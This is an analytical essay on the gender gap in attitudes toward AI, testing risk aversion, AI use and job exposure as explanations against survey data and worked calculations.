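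Exposure to AI was harder to measure because nobody knows which jobs AI will eventually change. The researchers mainly used education as a stand-in, assuming that more educated people can adapt more easily. In supplementary analyses, they used measures based on people's jobs. Women tended to have more exposed jobs than men, partly because they do more clerical, administrative and service work. The researchers, whom Ulea quotes, argue that women are more exposed both in jobs AI could improve and in jobs it could replace.

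Differences in education can't explain why women are more worried about AI than men. People with university degrees saw less risk in AI, but women in the United States and Canada are at least as likely as men to have a degree. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Differences between jobs could still matter, and the measures based on jobs are a better test of that.

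The researchers also asked participants to describe AI's benefits and risks in their own words. Women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to write that they didn't know the benefits, and two to three points more likely to write that they were not sure or that there were none. Men more often named efficiency, productivity, and advances in medicine and science. This fits the American polls in which the clearest difference is women's lack of enthusiasm. These answers are weaker evidence of risk aversion, because a person can fail to think of benefits without disliking uncertainty.

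### When the job gains are certain

The study also included an experiment in which participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the probability, from 100% down to 30%, that the AI would create more jobs at the company than it destroyed. Participants then rated their support for the company's plan on a five-point scale.

When the benefits were 100% certain, men and women were about equally supportive. When the likelihood was 30%, support was lower among both but had fallen further among women, averaging 2.63 compared with 2.98 among men. In an earlier conference abstract, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also reported that women's support for government intervention increased as the benefits became less certain. Men's support for regulation barely changed, according to ScienceBlog.

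Magistro concluded that the gender gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment rules out one alternative, that women oppose AI at work whatever its effects. It also counts against the idea that women oppose it mainly because they expect to lose their own jobs. A company can gain jobs overall while some of its employees lose theirs, so a guaranteed net gain shouldn't fully reassure someone with that fear.

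But the experiment changed more than uncertainty. Suppose the company gains 100 jobs if things go well and loses 100 if they go badly. With a 100% chance of success, the expected result is a gain of 100 jobs. With a 30% chance, it is

$$0.3\times 100-0.7\times 100=-40.$$

The less certain plan is also worse on average, so even someone with no risk aversion would support it less. If women care more than men about whether workers keep their jobs, their support would fall faster even if they were no more risk-averse.

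Adding a scenario in which job losses are certain would separate the two explanations. If women dislike uncertainty, the gap should shrink again. If they care more about jobs, it should be widest in this scenario. Researchers could also hold the average outcome fixed and compare a certain gain of 20 jobs with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60. Risk-averse people would prefer the certain gain, while people who care only about the expected number of jobs would have no preference.

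### How much does risk aversion account for?

In the survey half of the study, men and women who chose the gamble saw about the same amount of risk in AI. The gender gap appeared only among people who took the certain $1,000, which complicates the explanation that it comes from general sensitivity to risk.

The link between risk aversion and worry about AI was stronger among women than among men. If risk aversion were a simple mediator that explained the whole gap, men and women who made the same choice would have been equally worried about AI, on average, whichever choice it was. This interaction also means that the usual indirect effect, $a\times b$, has no single value, because $b$ depends on gender.

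The gap then has two parts. Let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the shares of women and men who take the certain money, $d$ the extra worry among risk-averse men compared with gamblers, and $g$ the further extra worry among risk-averse women. If male and female gamblers worry equally,

$$\text{gap}=(p_w-p_m)\,d+p_w\,g.$$

The first part exists because more women than men are risk-averse. The second is the disagreement between men and women who are both risk-averse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of women and 65% of men take the certain money, that $d$ is 0.4 and that $g$ is 0.54. The two parts are

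$$0.15\times 0.4+0.8\times 0.54\approx 0.06+0.43=0.49,$$

which matches the half-point gap in the study. Only an eighth of it comes from the difference in risk aversion. Using the stronger link found among women in place of $d$ raises that to 0.14 points, or a bit less than a third.

A 15-percentage-point difference in risk aversion between men and women could explain the whole gap only if risk-averse people scored about 3.3 points higher on the 0–10 scale than gamblers of the same gender, which is nearly seven times the gender gap.

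The lottery question groups someone who would turn down a 50% chance of $2,100 with someone who would turn down a 50% chance of $10,000. If the women in that group were more risk-averse than the men, risk aversion would still explain some of the remaining disagreement. But no gap appeared among the people who gambled, even though they also differ in how much they like risk.

There may have been a gender gap among the gamblers that went undetected. If a quarter of the participants gambled and their answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on their gender gap would be nearly 0.4 points, before accounting for weights. The contrast between gamblers and everyone else is therefore less certain than the overall gap.

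### Are women more risk-averse than men?

The explanation also depends on women being more risk-averse than men, and economists disagree about whether they are. According to IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, many experiments and surveys have found women to be more risk-averse, but more recent evidence suggests that the difference is smaller than researchers once thought and depends on how they measure it.

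Nelson (2012), in *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?*, criticises economists for moving from averages to claims about what women are like. A difference in averages can be statistically significant even when most men and women are alike. If risk aversion followed a bell curve and women scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than men on average, the two curves would overlap by 88%. A randomly chosen woman would be more risk-averse than a randomly chosen man only 58% of the time. Nelson (2013) also argues that stereotypes and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's expectations) have made the difference look better established in economics than it is.

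The measured gender gap in risk aversion depends heavily on the task. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* pooled 54 experiments with about 7,000 participants, all using a method devised by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants choose repeatedly between a lottery with two similar prizes and a riskier one with a large and a tiny prize. The chance of winning the larger prize in each lottery rises with every choice, and the later someone switches to the riskier lottery, the more risk-averse they are. Gender differences appeared in fewer than 10% of these experiments and were negligible in the pooled data.

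In the wider literature, gender differences were more common in tasks that offered a safe option and fixed probabilities. The lottery question in the *PNAS Nexus* study has both a safe option ($1,000 for certain) and a fixed probability (50%). Women may therefore prefer certainty more strongly than men do without being more averse to every kind of risk. This would fit the experiment, in which the gap disappeared when the job gains became certain.

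Careless answers can also create an apparent difference. *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 2,204 fifth graders in China, aged 10 or 11, by the economist James Heckman and three colleagues. The children chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and gambles that became steadily more attractive. After accounting for guessing and mistakes, the researchers found that girls were not inherently more risk-averse than boys and that gender differences depended on the size of the reward.

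Suppose two groups would both choose the safe option 30% of the time if they paid attention, but one never guesses and the other guesses on 40% of its choices. The second group will choose the safe option $0.6\times 30+0.4\times 50=38\%$ of the time and look more risk-averse because of its guessing. Researchers can't detect this from a single lottery question. The Chinese study can't settle the matter for adults in North America, though, and gender differences in risk-taking could develop after age 11.

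Dawson (2023), in *Gender differences in optimism, loss aversion and attitudes towards risk*, calls the gender difference in risk attitudes well established and tries to explain it with data from a large British panel. PsyPost's *New research uncovers psychological factors behind the gender gap in risk preferences* reports that women were less willing than men to take risks, less optimistic, and more loss-averse, meaning that losses affected them more strongly than gains of the same size. It also reports that optimism and loss aversion explained a significant part of the difference, even after he accounted for personality. The measures mainly concerned household finances, so the results may not apply to fears about technology.

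Nelson's point about individuals doesn't refute the explanation for AI, because the gap in AI attitudes is also a difference between averages, and women's and men's views of AI overlap heavily too. The size of the difference in risk aversion is a more serious problem. In Clearer Thinking's study of 403 Americans, women were about 0.27 standard deviations more concerned about AI than men with the same other traits. If women are 0.3 standard deviations more risk-averse, then each standard deviation of risk aversion would have to raise concern about AI by

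$$\frac{0.27}{0.3}=0.9$$

standard deviations to explain the whole gap. Risk aversion and worry about AI would have to be almost the same thing. With a more plausible link of 0.2, risk aversion would explain 0.06 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap.

Risk aversion might explain somewhat more of the gender gap if it were measured more accurately. If half of the variation in a test of risk aversion were random noise, the true gender difference would be about 0.42 standard deviations instead of 0.3. The link between risk aversion and perceived AI risk needed to explain the gap would then fall to 0.64, which is still very strong.

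### What risk aversion predicts about extinction

The surveys show no especially wide gender gap in the perceived likelihood of human extinction. A general sensitivity to risk might be expected to produce one, because extinction is the worst outcome the surveys cover.

"Sensitivity to risk" could mean a tendency to see more danger in everything. Flynn and his colleagues took this approach when they asked people how dangerous various hazards were. If women are more sensitive in this sense, they should also think extinction from AI is more likely. The lack of a gender gap in those estimates is evidence against this version of the explanation, although women's doubts about superhuman AI could be hiding some of the effect.

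Risk aversion, as economists use the term, is a preference and doesn't affect how likely people think an outcome is. A man and a woman could both put the chance of extinction at 5% but differ in how much they would give up to avoid it. A gender difference in risk aversion would therefore predict a gap in concern about extinction and in support for caution, even if men and women thought extinction equally likely.

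Dawson explains gender differences in risk attitudes by pessimism and loss aversion. Pessimism should raise women's estimates of how likely AI is to end humanity, while loss aversion should make women more afraid than men who give the same estimate. Women's and men's estimates are similar, so loss aversion is the more promising explanation for the gender gap in fear of extinction.

Opinions about a pause on some AI research provide some support for the economists' version. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, men were more opposed to a pause than women, although both groups gave similar answers on the likelihood of extinction. Women may be more willing to give up benefits for safety, but men's greater optimism about AI could also explain the difference, even if men were just as risk-averse as women.

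Direct measures of fear show a small gap at most. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared 1,151 men and women on nine dimensions of their feelings about AI. On fear of a "cybernetic revolt", women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. A revolt by machines is closer to extinction than most of the worries in general surveys, though not the same. Men were more anxious than women about AI replacing jobs (2.95 against 2.83) and about interacting with AI (2.91 against 2.70). If women were more sensitive to risk in general, they should have been more anxious on these dimensions too.

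The lottery question in the *PNAS Nexus* study may also have little to do with fear of extinction. It offers a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, so the worst result is winning nothing. Extinction is an enormous loss that most people consider fairly unlikely, and it would affect everyone, whether or not they chose to take the risk. Someone can turn down the bet out of ordinary financial caution without thinking about extinction at all. Extinction risk from AI also involves no equivalent of the certain $1,000, because neither developing AI nor stopping it guarantees that humanity survives. If women differ from men mainly in how much they value a sure thing, that difference would have little effect on their answers about extinction.

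Age differences also fit this explanation poorly. Willingness to take risks generally declines with age, so if risk aversion were the main source of concern about extinction, older people should be the most concerned. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, however, Americans under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Older and younger people differ in many other ways, so risk aversion could still contribute to concern among people of the same age, but other influences must be strong enough to reverse the expected age pattern.

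## Does familiarity with AI reduce worry?

People who use AI regularly have a better opinion of it, but this explains little of the gender gap. Men use AI more than women, though the difference is too small to explain much of the gap in attitudes, and male and female AI experts differ in their views of AI at least as much as other men and women do. Familiarity may even go with more worry about extinction. In two American polls, people who used AI often or claimed to know a great deal about it were more concerned than others that it would end humanity.

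### Do men still use AI more?

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that men used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) more than women did almost everywhere. Across 12 of the studies, women had 22% lower odds of using it, according to *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (Jackson, 2025). Odds are the share of people who use AI divided by the share who don't, so if half of men used AI, about 44% of women would, a gap of six percentage points.

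Poets&Quants (2026), a news site about business schools, describes an update by three of the same researchers that draws on 76 sources from more than 100 countries. In the studies that reported on both men and women, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. The update also gives the gap as 22%, but here that means men's rate of use was 22% higher than women's. By the same figures, women's odds of using generative AI were 29% lower than men's. That doesn't show that the gap has grown, because the two analyses combine different studies. The update found that the gap had narrowed over time and then stalled at around 16% in early 2025.

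OpenAI's data on its own users show a much larger change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated users' gender from their first names. About 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023 (Harvard Gazette, 2025), but by the summer of 2025 women made up 52% of users (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Study Reveals How People Really Use ChatGPT*, 2025). Names can show broad trends but are not an accurate measure of use by gender, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025).

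Both results could be right. OpenAI counted only ChatGPT users, and someone who asks it one question a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Poets&Quants reports that women spend less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools. Jackson also reports that women were only 31.2% of the users of Claude, a rival chatbot.

Men and women also use AI for different things. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 19% of American men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding, 38% and 24% to amuse themselves, and 31% and 20% to draft or proofread text.

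*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) reports that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women in the United Kingdom used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week in 2023 and 2024. Its figures imply that roughly 18% of men and 13% of women said in 2024 that they could explain AI in detail, though such answers may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

### Do users have a better opinion of AI?

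Regular users of AI are much more positive about it than other people. In YouGov's June 2025 poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, 32% used AI tools at least weekly. Of these, 51% expected AI to affect society positively and 27% negatively. The figures for all Americans were 26% and 47%, which implies about 14% and 56% among people who used AI less often or not at all.

Use could therefore be a mediator of the gender gap, and the formula $a \times b$ gives a rough idea of its size. Let $a$ be the 8.5-point difference between men's and women's use in the 2026 update, and $b$ the 29-point difference in negative expectations between weekly users and everyone else. The product is

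$$0.085\times 29\approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, women were ten percentage points more likely than men to expect AI to have negative effects on society. Men's higher rate of weekly AI use would account for about a quarter of that gap. To account for all of it, their rate would have to be about 34 points higher than women's. This estimate combines international and American figures, and it probably overstates the effect of use, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

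Clearer Thinking tested this more directly with a regression, and women were still more concerned than men with the same self-rated knowledge of AI.

The timing is another problem for this explanation. The American gender gap in concern predates ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center still found a ten-point gap in June 2025, when OpenAI's data showed slightly more women than men using the chatbot.

Americans have not become less worried as more of them have tried AI. The share who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% at the end of that year, according to YouGov. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society then rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. This is only weak evidence that using AI doesn't reduce worry, because bad news about AI could have outweighed a calming effect.

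Studies of knowledge, as opposed to use, give mixed results. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about certain risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk. These findings are compatible, since someone can trust a chatbot to summarise a document and still think AI is dangerous.

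### Are users more afraid of extinction?

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used the tools.

Age probably explains part of this 26-point gap, since young people were more worried about extinction and very probably more likely to use AI. The answers about other threats support this. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other causes of extinction, which is hard to explain by chatbot use. But users and non-users were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), one of the two threats on which young and old also agreed.

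Age is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Concern was 60% among adults under 30, 30% among those aged 65 and over and 46% overall, which implies about 47% for everyone in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frequent users were 40% under 30, 55% middle-aged and 5% aged 65 or over, while people who never used AI were 10%, 55% and 35%. If use made no difference among people of the same age, the expected shares would be

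$$0.40\times 60+0.55\times 47+0.05\times 30\approx 51\%$$

of frequent users and

$$0.10\times 60+0.55\times 47+0.35\times 30\approx 42\%$$

of people who never used AI. Age would then account for nine of the 26 points. Even if every frequent user had been under 30, the expected share would have been 60%, slightly less than the 63% YouGov found.

"Not sure" answers may account for some of the remaining gap. Frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about a pause in AI development. If 5% of frequent users and 25% of people who never used AI were also unsure about extinction, then 66% and 49% of those with an opinion would be concerned, a gap of 17 points instead of 26.

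Self-rated knowledge shows a similar but weaker pattern. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI told YouGov they were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all 1,110 respondents. Only 12% of Americans claimed that much knowledge, the same share Quinnipiac University (2025) found that April. In YouGov's sample, this is about 130 people. If the weights were as uneven as in YouGov's August 2025 poll, the 15-point gap between them and everyone else has a margin of error of about 12 points. Age could easily explain a gap this uncertain.

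Having worked in technology makes no clear difference to how worried people are. In YouGov's survey of 2,177 US adult citizens in February and March 2026, people who had ever worked in the industry were only two percentage points more likely than all Americans to be concerned that a technology would end the human race. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer were unsure. Among people with an opinion, 46% of those with technology experience and 48% of all Americans were concerned.

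None of these polls supports the idea that men worry less than women about extinction because they know AI better. If use raised concern by the full 26 points found in 2023, men's greater use would make them about two points more worried than women. That could hide a small part of any gender gap caused by extra worry among women.

People who have seen what AI can do may find it easier to believe that it will surpass humans. In the 2026 survey, 54% of people who had worked in technology thought a technology would probably eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all Americans. Women's greater doubts about superhuman AI might come partly from using AI less, although no survey described here tested this.

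### Men and women who work on AI

If men worry less because they understand AI better, the gender gap should shrink among people who all understand it well. Pew Research Center tested this by surveying 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024, whom it recruited by emailing authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences. About 750 of the respondents (74%) were men and about 210 (21%) were women. Of the experts, 98% had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the 5,410 US adults Pew surveyed in August.

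Of the experts, 20% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public and also found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit. But people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to make it their career, so these differences don't show that expertise reduces worry.

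In Pew Research Center's survey, the gap between men and women was wider among experts than among the public. Percentage-point differences can mislead here because so few members of the public gave favourable answers, so the table also shows odds ratios, which divide the higher odds by the lower. A ratio of 1 means no gap.

| Answer | Public: men, women | Odds ratio | Experts: men, women | Odds ratio |
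|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US | 22%, 12% | 2.1 | 63%, 36% | 3.0 |
| More excited than concerned | 15%, 7% | 2.3 | 53%, 30% | 2.6 |
| More concerned than excited | 46%, 55% | 1.4 | 11%, 24% | 2.6 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 31%, 18% | 2.0 | 81%, 64% | 2.4 |
| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 18%, 9% | 2.2 | 58%, 30% | 3.2 |

The gap between men and women is wider among experts in every row, whether measured in percentage points or odds ratios. Some of the differences between the odds ratios could be sampling error, but nothing suggests that expertise narrows the gap.

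Age can't explain the 27-point gap between male and female experts, because the share expecting a positive impact on the country was almost the same among those under 30 (57%), those aged 30 to 44 (56%) and those aged 45 and over (54%). The type of employer can't explain it either. Among university experts, 55% expected a positive impact, compared with 63% of those at private companies, so even if every woman had worked at a university and every man at a company, the gap would have been only about eight points.

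Their research fields might explain more. Pew's list included conferences on fairness, ethics and accountability as well as highly technical ones. If women were more likely to come from the fairness and ethics conferences, they may have spent their careers studying AI's failures. This would fit the detailed answers, in which some of the largest gender gaps among experts were on data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. Men and women were about equally worried about impersonation and job losses.

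Women with expertise may also see reasons for concern that men notice less. Half of the male experts but 27% of the female experts thought people who design AI take women's perspectives into account at least somewhat well. Among the public, the gap was smaller (33% of men and 22% of women).

Only 12% of the people Pew contacted for the survey responded, and Pew did not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. If optimistic men and worried women were more likely to respond, the survey would exaggerate the gender gap. Pew also did not ask about extinction, so male and female experts might still agree about that risk.

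### Does worry keep women from using AI?

Women may use AI less because they worry about it. Otis and colleagues found that the gender gap in use remained even when men and women had equal access, so differences in access do not fully explain it.

Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's concern about AI's harm to society is part of the reason. They used a British government survey of 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 different adults in 2024. For each person, they calculated what share of four risks (to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs) the person associated with AI. The average was about 0.2, or fewer than one of the four.

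The gap between men and women in weekly personal use of AI was about five points overall but much wider among the 490 people who saw AI as a risk to mental health. The study puts the gap in this group at 16.8 points in its text and 19.5 in an appendix table. In the table, 33% of the men and 14% of the women in this group were weekly users, compared with 21% of men and 16% of women in the whole sample. The gap was wider mainly because worried men used AI more than other men, which is odd if worry discourages use. The figures on data privacy fit the argument better. Among people who named that risk, 12% of women used AI weekly, a smaller share than among women in general, while men's use was about average.

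The largest of the many gaps the researchers calculated was 45.7 points, among people who both saw a risk to mental health and said they knew a lot about AI. The largest result in a long list is usually an overestimate. If knowledge and worry were unrelated, this group would contain only about 75 people, and the margin of error would be around 20 points. Among people worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap was only six points.

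The researchers also tested how well worry predicts use. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, separately for men and women in three age groups. Perceived risk was among the two most useful predictors for women in every age group, but only the fifth most useful for men aged 18 to 35. The models were not very accurate. Given one frequent user and one other person, they ranked the frequent user higher 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trait's usefulness as a predictor also doesn't show whether it raises or lowers use.

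To study change, the researchers matched each person from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same gender and similar age, education and occupation. They then looked at matches in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, or claimed to understand AI better. These are the shares of 18- to 35-year-olds using AI for personal purposes:

| In 2024, the matched person | Women, 2023 to 2024 | Men, 2023 to 2024 |
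|---|---|---|
| Was more optimistic about AI | 14% to 34% | 22% to 38% |
| Claimed to understand AI better | 18% to 31% | 19% to 46% |

Greater understanding of AI was associated with a wider gender gap in use, which rose from one point to 15. If the link is causal, teaching young people about AI would not bring women's use up to men's. Greater optimism was associated with a narrower gap, which fell from eight points to four. Use rose by 20 points among optimistic women and 16 points among optimistic men. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, but the two increases are too similar to show that optimism matters more for women.

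Matching has a more basic problem, which is that each pair consists of two different people, so the study never observed anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in both years half of young women were optimists, 35% of whom used AI, and half were pessimists, 15% of whom did. Matching pessimists from 2023 with optimists from 2024 would make use appear to rise from 15% to 35%, although nothing had changed. The comparison would show only that optimists use AI more than pessimists, which could be because optimism encourages use, use creates optimism, or a third trait such as curiosity leads to both. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes and call for studies that follow the same people over time.

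Their argument may not apply to fear of extinction, which was not one of the four risks. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, the people who used AI most were more afraid of extinction than those who never used it, so their fear evidently did not stop them from using it.

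## Do jobs exposed to AI account for the gaps?

Jobs probably explain only a small part of the gaps. Women hold more of the jobs that AI could take over, but men's and women's jobs don't differ enough to produce most of the gender gap in concern. Graduates also tend to have jobs that are more exposed to AI, yet recent American polls don't show that they are clearly more worried. Young Americans have found it harder to get into exposed jobs since late 2022. That may help explain why they have turned against AI, but not why they were already more afraid of extinction in April 2023.

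### How a job gets an exposure score

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or substantially change. Many American measures start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could by itself at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A job's score is the average of its task scores.

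Anthropic combines these scores with records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. A task that AI could speed up counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use. It counts fully if Claude does the whole task and half if a person does it with Claude's help. Tasks that take up more of the working week get more weight.

An office clerk's week might look like this (the hours and ratings are invented):

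| Task | Share of week | Could AI speed it up? | Does AI do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 40% | 1 | 1 (fully automated) |
| Drafting letters | 30% | 1 | 0.5 (with a person) |
| Processing invoices | 20% | 0.5 | 0 (rarely) |
| Sorting post and greeting visitors | 10% | 0 | 0 (never) |

Weighted by time, the clerk's theoretical exposure is

$$0.4\times 1+0.3\times 1+0.2\times 0.5+0.1\times 0=0.80,$$

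and the exposure observed in practice is $0.4+0.15=0.55$. For real office and administrative jobs as a group, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 90%. The two measures can be far apart. In computing and mathematical jobs, theoretical exposure is 94%, but Claude covers only 33% of the tasks.

A high score doesn't mean the job will disappear. If AI halved the time the clerk spends on data and letters, the same work would take 65% of a week. An employer with a fixed amount of paperwork could then manage with 65 of its 100 clerks, while one whose paperwork grew by 54% would still need all 100. AI can also make a worker more valuable by taking over dull tasks and leaving more time for those that need judgement. The theoretical score is the same in all these cases, and Anthropic's half weight for assisted work separates them only roughly.

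### Women's jobs and women's worry

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's because more women do clerical work. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and Poland's National Research Institute published an index of jobs' exposure to AI, based on nearly 30,000 job descriptions. According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), the jobs at highest risk of automation made up 9.6% of women's employment in high-income countries, nearly three times the share for men. Worldwide, they made up 4.7% of women's employment and 2.4% of men's.

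Anthropic found a similar pattern in the United States, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release. Women's share of the quarter of workers most exposed to AI was 16 percentage points higher than their share of the 30% with no measured exposure.

Some exposed workers would also find it much harder than others to change jobs. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored occupations on workers' savings, age, transferable skills and the density of the local labour market. Of the 37.1 million American workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 6.1 million were also in the bottom quarter for ability to adapt, and 86% of those were women. The largest such occupations included office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (965,000).

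The total depends on the method. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives 6.1 million workers in the working paper and 3.3 million in a version for a book. Both groups are mainly clerical and administrative workers.

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's, so the first condition for a mediator holds, but the difference is small compared with the gap in attitudes. The table gives $a\times b$ for three definitions of an exposed job, assuming that such a job makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. That assumed effect is generous, about as large as the difference in pessimism between weekly AI users and everyone else.

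| Exposed jobs | Share of working women | Share of working men | Gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest automation risk, high-income countries (UN News) | 9.6% | about 3.3% | 1.9 points |
| Most exposed quarter, US (Anthropic) | about 29% | about 21% | 2.4 points |
| Exposed and least able to adapt, US (Manning and colleagues) | about 8% | about 1% | 2 points |

The American shares are estimates that assume women are 47% of workers. The second row also assumes that women hold 55% of the most exposed jobs and 39% of the unexposed ones, which fits Anthropic's 16-point difference. In June 2025, the gender gap in concern among all US adults was ten points, so jobs would explain at most about a quarter of it. Under the first and third definitions, jobs couldn't explain the whole gap even if everyone in an exposed job were mainly concerned and nobody else was.

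The explanation also predicts no gender gap among people without jobs, unless they worry about a partner's job or one they hope to get. Roughly four in ten American adults do not have paid jobs. If men and women in that group had identical views, the gap among workers would have to be about 17 points to produce a ten-point gap overall. Breaking down responses by both gender and employment status could test this, ideally with retired people listed separately, since they have the least reason to worry about their own job prospects.

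If job exposure to AI explained the gender gap, men and women in the same occupation should agree about AI's risks. The best evidence on this is Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of AI experts, who shared a field but not necessarily a job. The gap between men and women was wider among these experts than among the public.

If exposed jobs caused the gender gap, it should be widest on questions about employment. But American men and women differed little in concern about job losses in 2024, and *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found men slightly more anxious than women about being replaced. Women also report less disruption at work. The job site ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women’s Employment Meets the AI Stress Test* found that 62.1% of women and 48.6% of men surveyed had seen no impact from AI on jobs or hiring at their company. Among recent graduates, 42.3% of women and 52.8% of men said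 that AI had reduced the number of jobs in their field. Women may be in more danger than they realise, but danger they haven't noticed can't explain their worry.

Comparisons between countries also provide some evidence against job exposure as the explanation for the gender gap. Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries the ILO analysed for a brief in March 2026. Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* (2026) reports that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. Yet Pew found women more concerned than men in only some of the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025. UN News reports that the gender difference in exposure is widest in Europe and Central Asia, but a German survey of 1,100 people found no significant gender gap in the perceived risk of AI. Small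 national samples can hide modest gaps, so this evidence is only moderate.

The *PNAS Nexus* study does count exposure as one of two drivers of the gender gap, but Northeastern Global News reports that this includes exposure to bias and widening inequality as well as to job losses. That broader claim could be right even if women's occupations explain little of the gap.

### Why aren't graduates more worried?

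Based on exposure alone, we would expect graduates to worry more. People with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of Anthropic's most exposed group and 4.5% of the unexposed group. The most exposed group also earned 47% more on average. These comparisons leave out the 45% of workers in between, so they don't show that exposure rises steadily with education.

The prediction also depends on the measure of exposure. The ILO's highest-risk category consists largely of clerical jobs, many of which don't require a degree. Lawyers, financial managers and software developers also score high on measures of what AI could speed up. Clerks without degrees should be more worried than lawyers if people worry mainly about being replaced, but the two groups might be equally worried if people worry about any large change to their work.

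In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, graduates and non-graduates were about equally concerned about AI. Having a job exposed to AI could still affect concern. If graduates were 20 percentage points more likely than other people to have an exposed job, and such a job made someone 30 points more likely to be concerned, the expected education gap would be six points, too small for that poll to detect reliably.

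Graduates may also feel more able to cope. Manning and colleagues found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million highly exposed workers, or 71%, were in occupations with an above-average ability to adapt. A software developer with savings and contacts in a large city can find another job more easily than a receptionist in a small town. Graduates could therefore face more disruption but fear it less, which would leave them about as worried overall as non-graduates. None of the polls on education measured whether people thought they could find another job, so they can't be used to check whether these influences cancel out.

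### Young workers and the "Canaries" study

The strongest evidence that exposure to AI has already hurt one group concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by theoretical exposure and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

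Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. It was at 89%, and

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%.$$

The same shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The decline among young workers happened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them lost or left their jobs.

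The type of exposure also mattered. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on automated use of Claude. Using Claude to assist workers had no clear link with employment in that age group and a slightly positive link among workers in their forties.

Other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this explanation by comparing young workers' employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Employment did 18 points worse in the most exposed fifth, and allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates didn't change that figure. But their measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects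 industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that remote work accounts for much of the pattern. In the payroll data, allowing for remote work reduced the estimate only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

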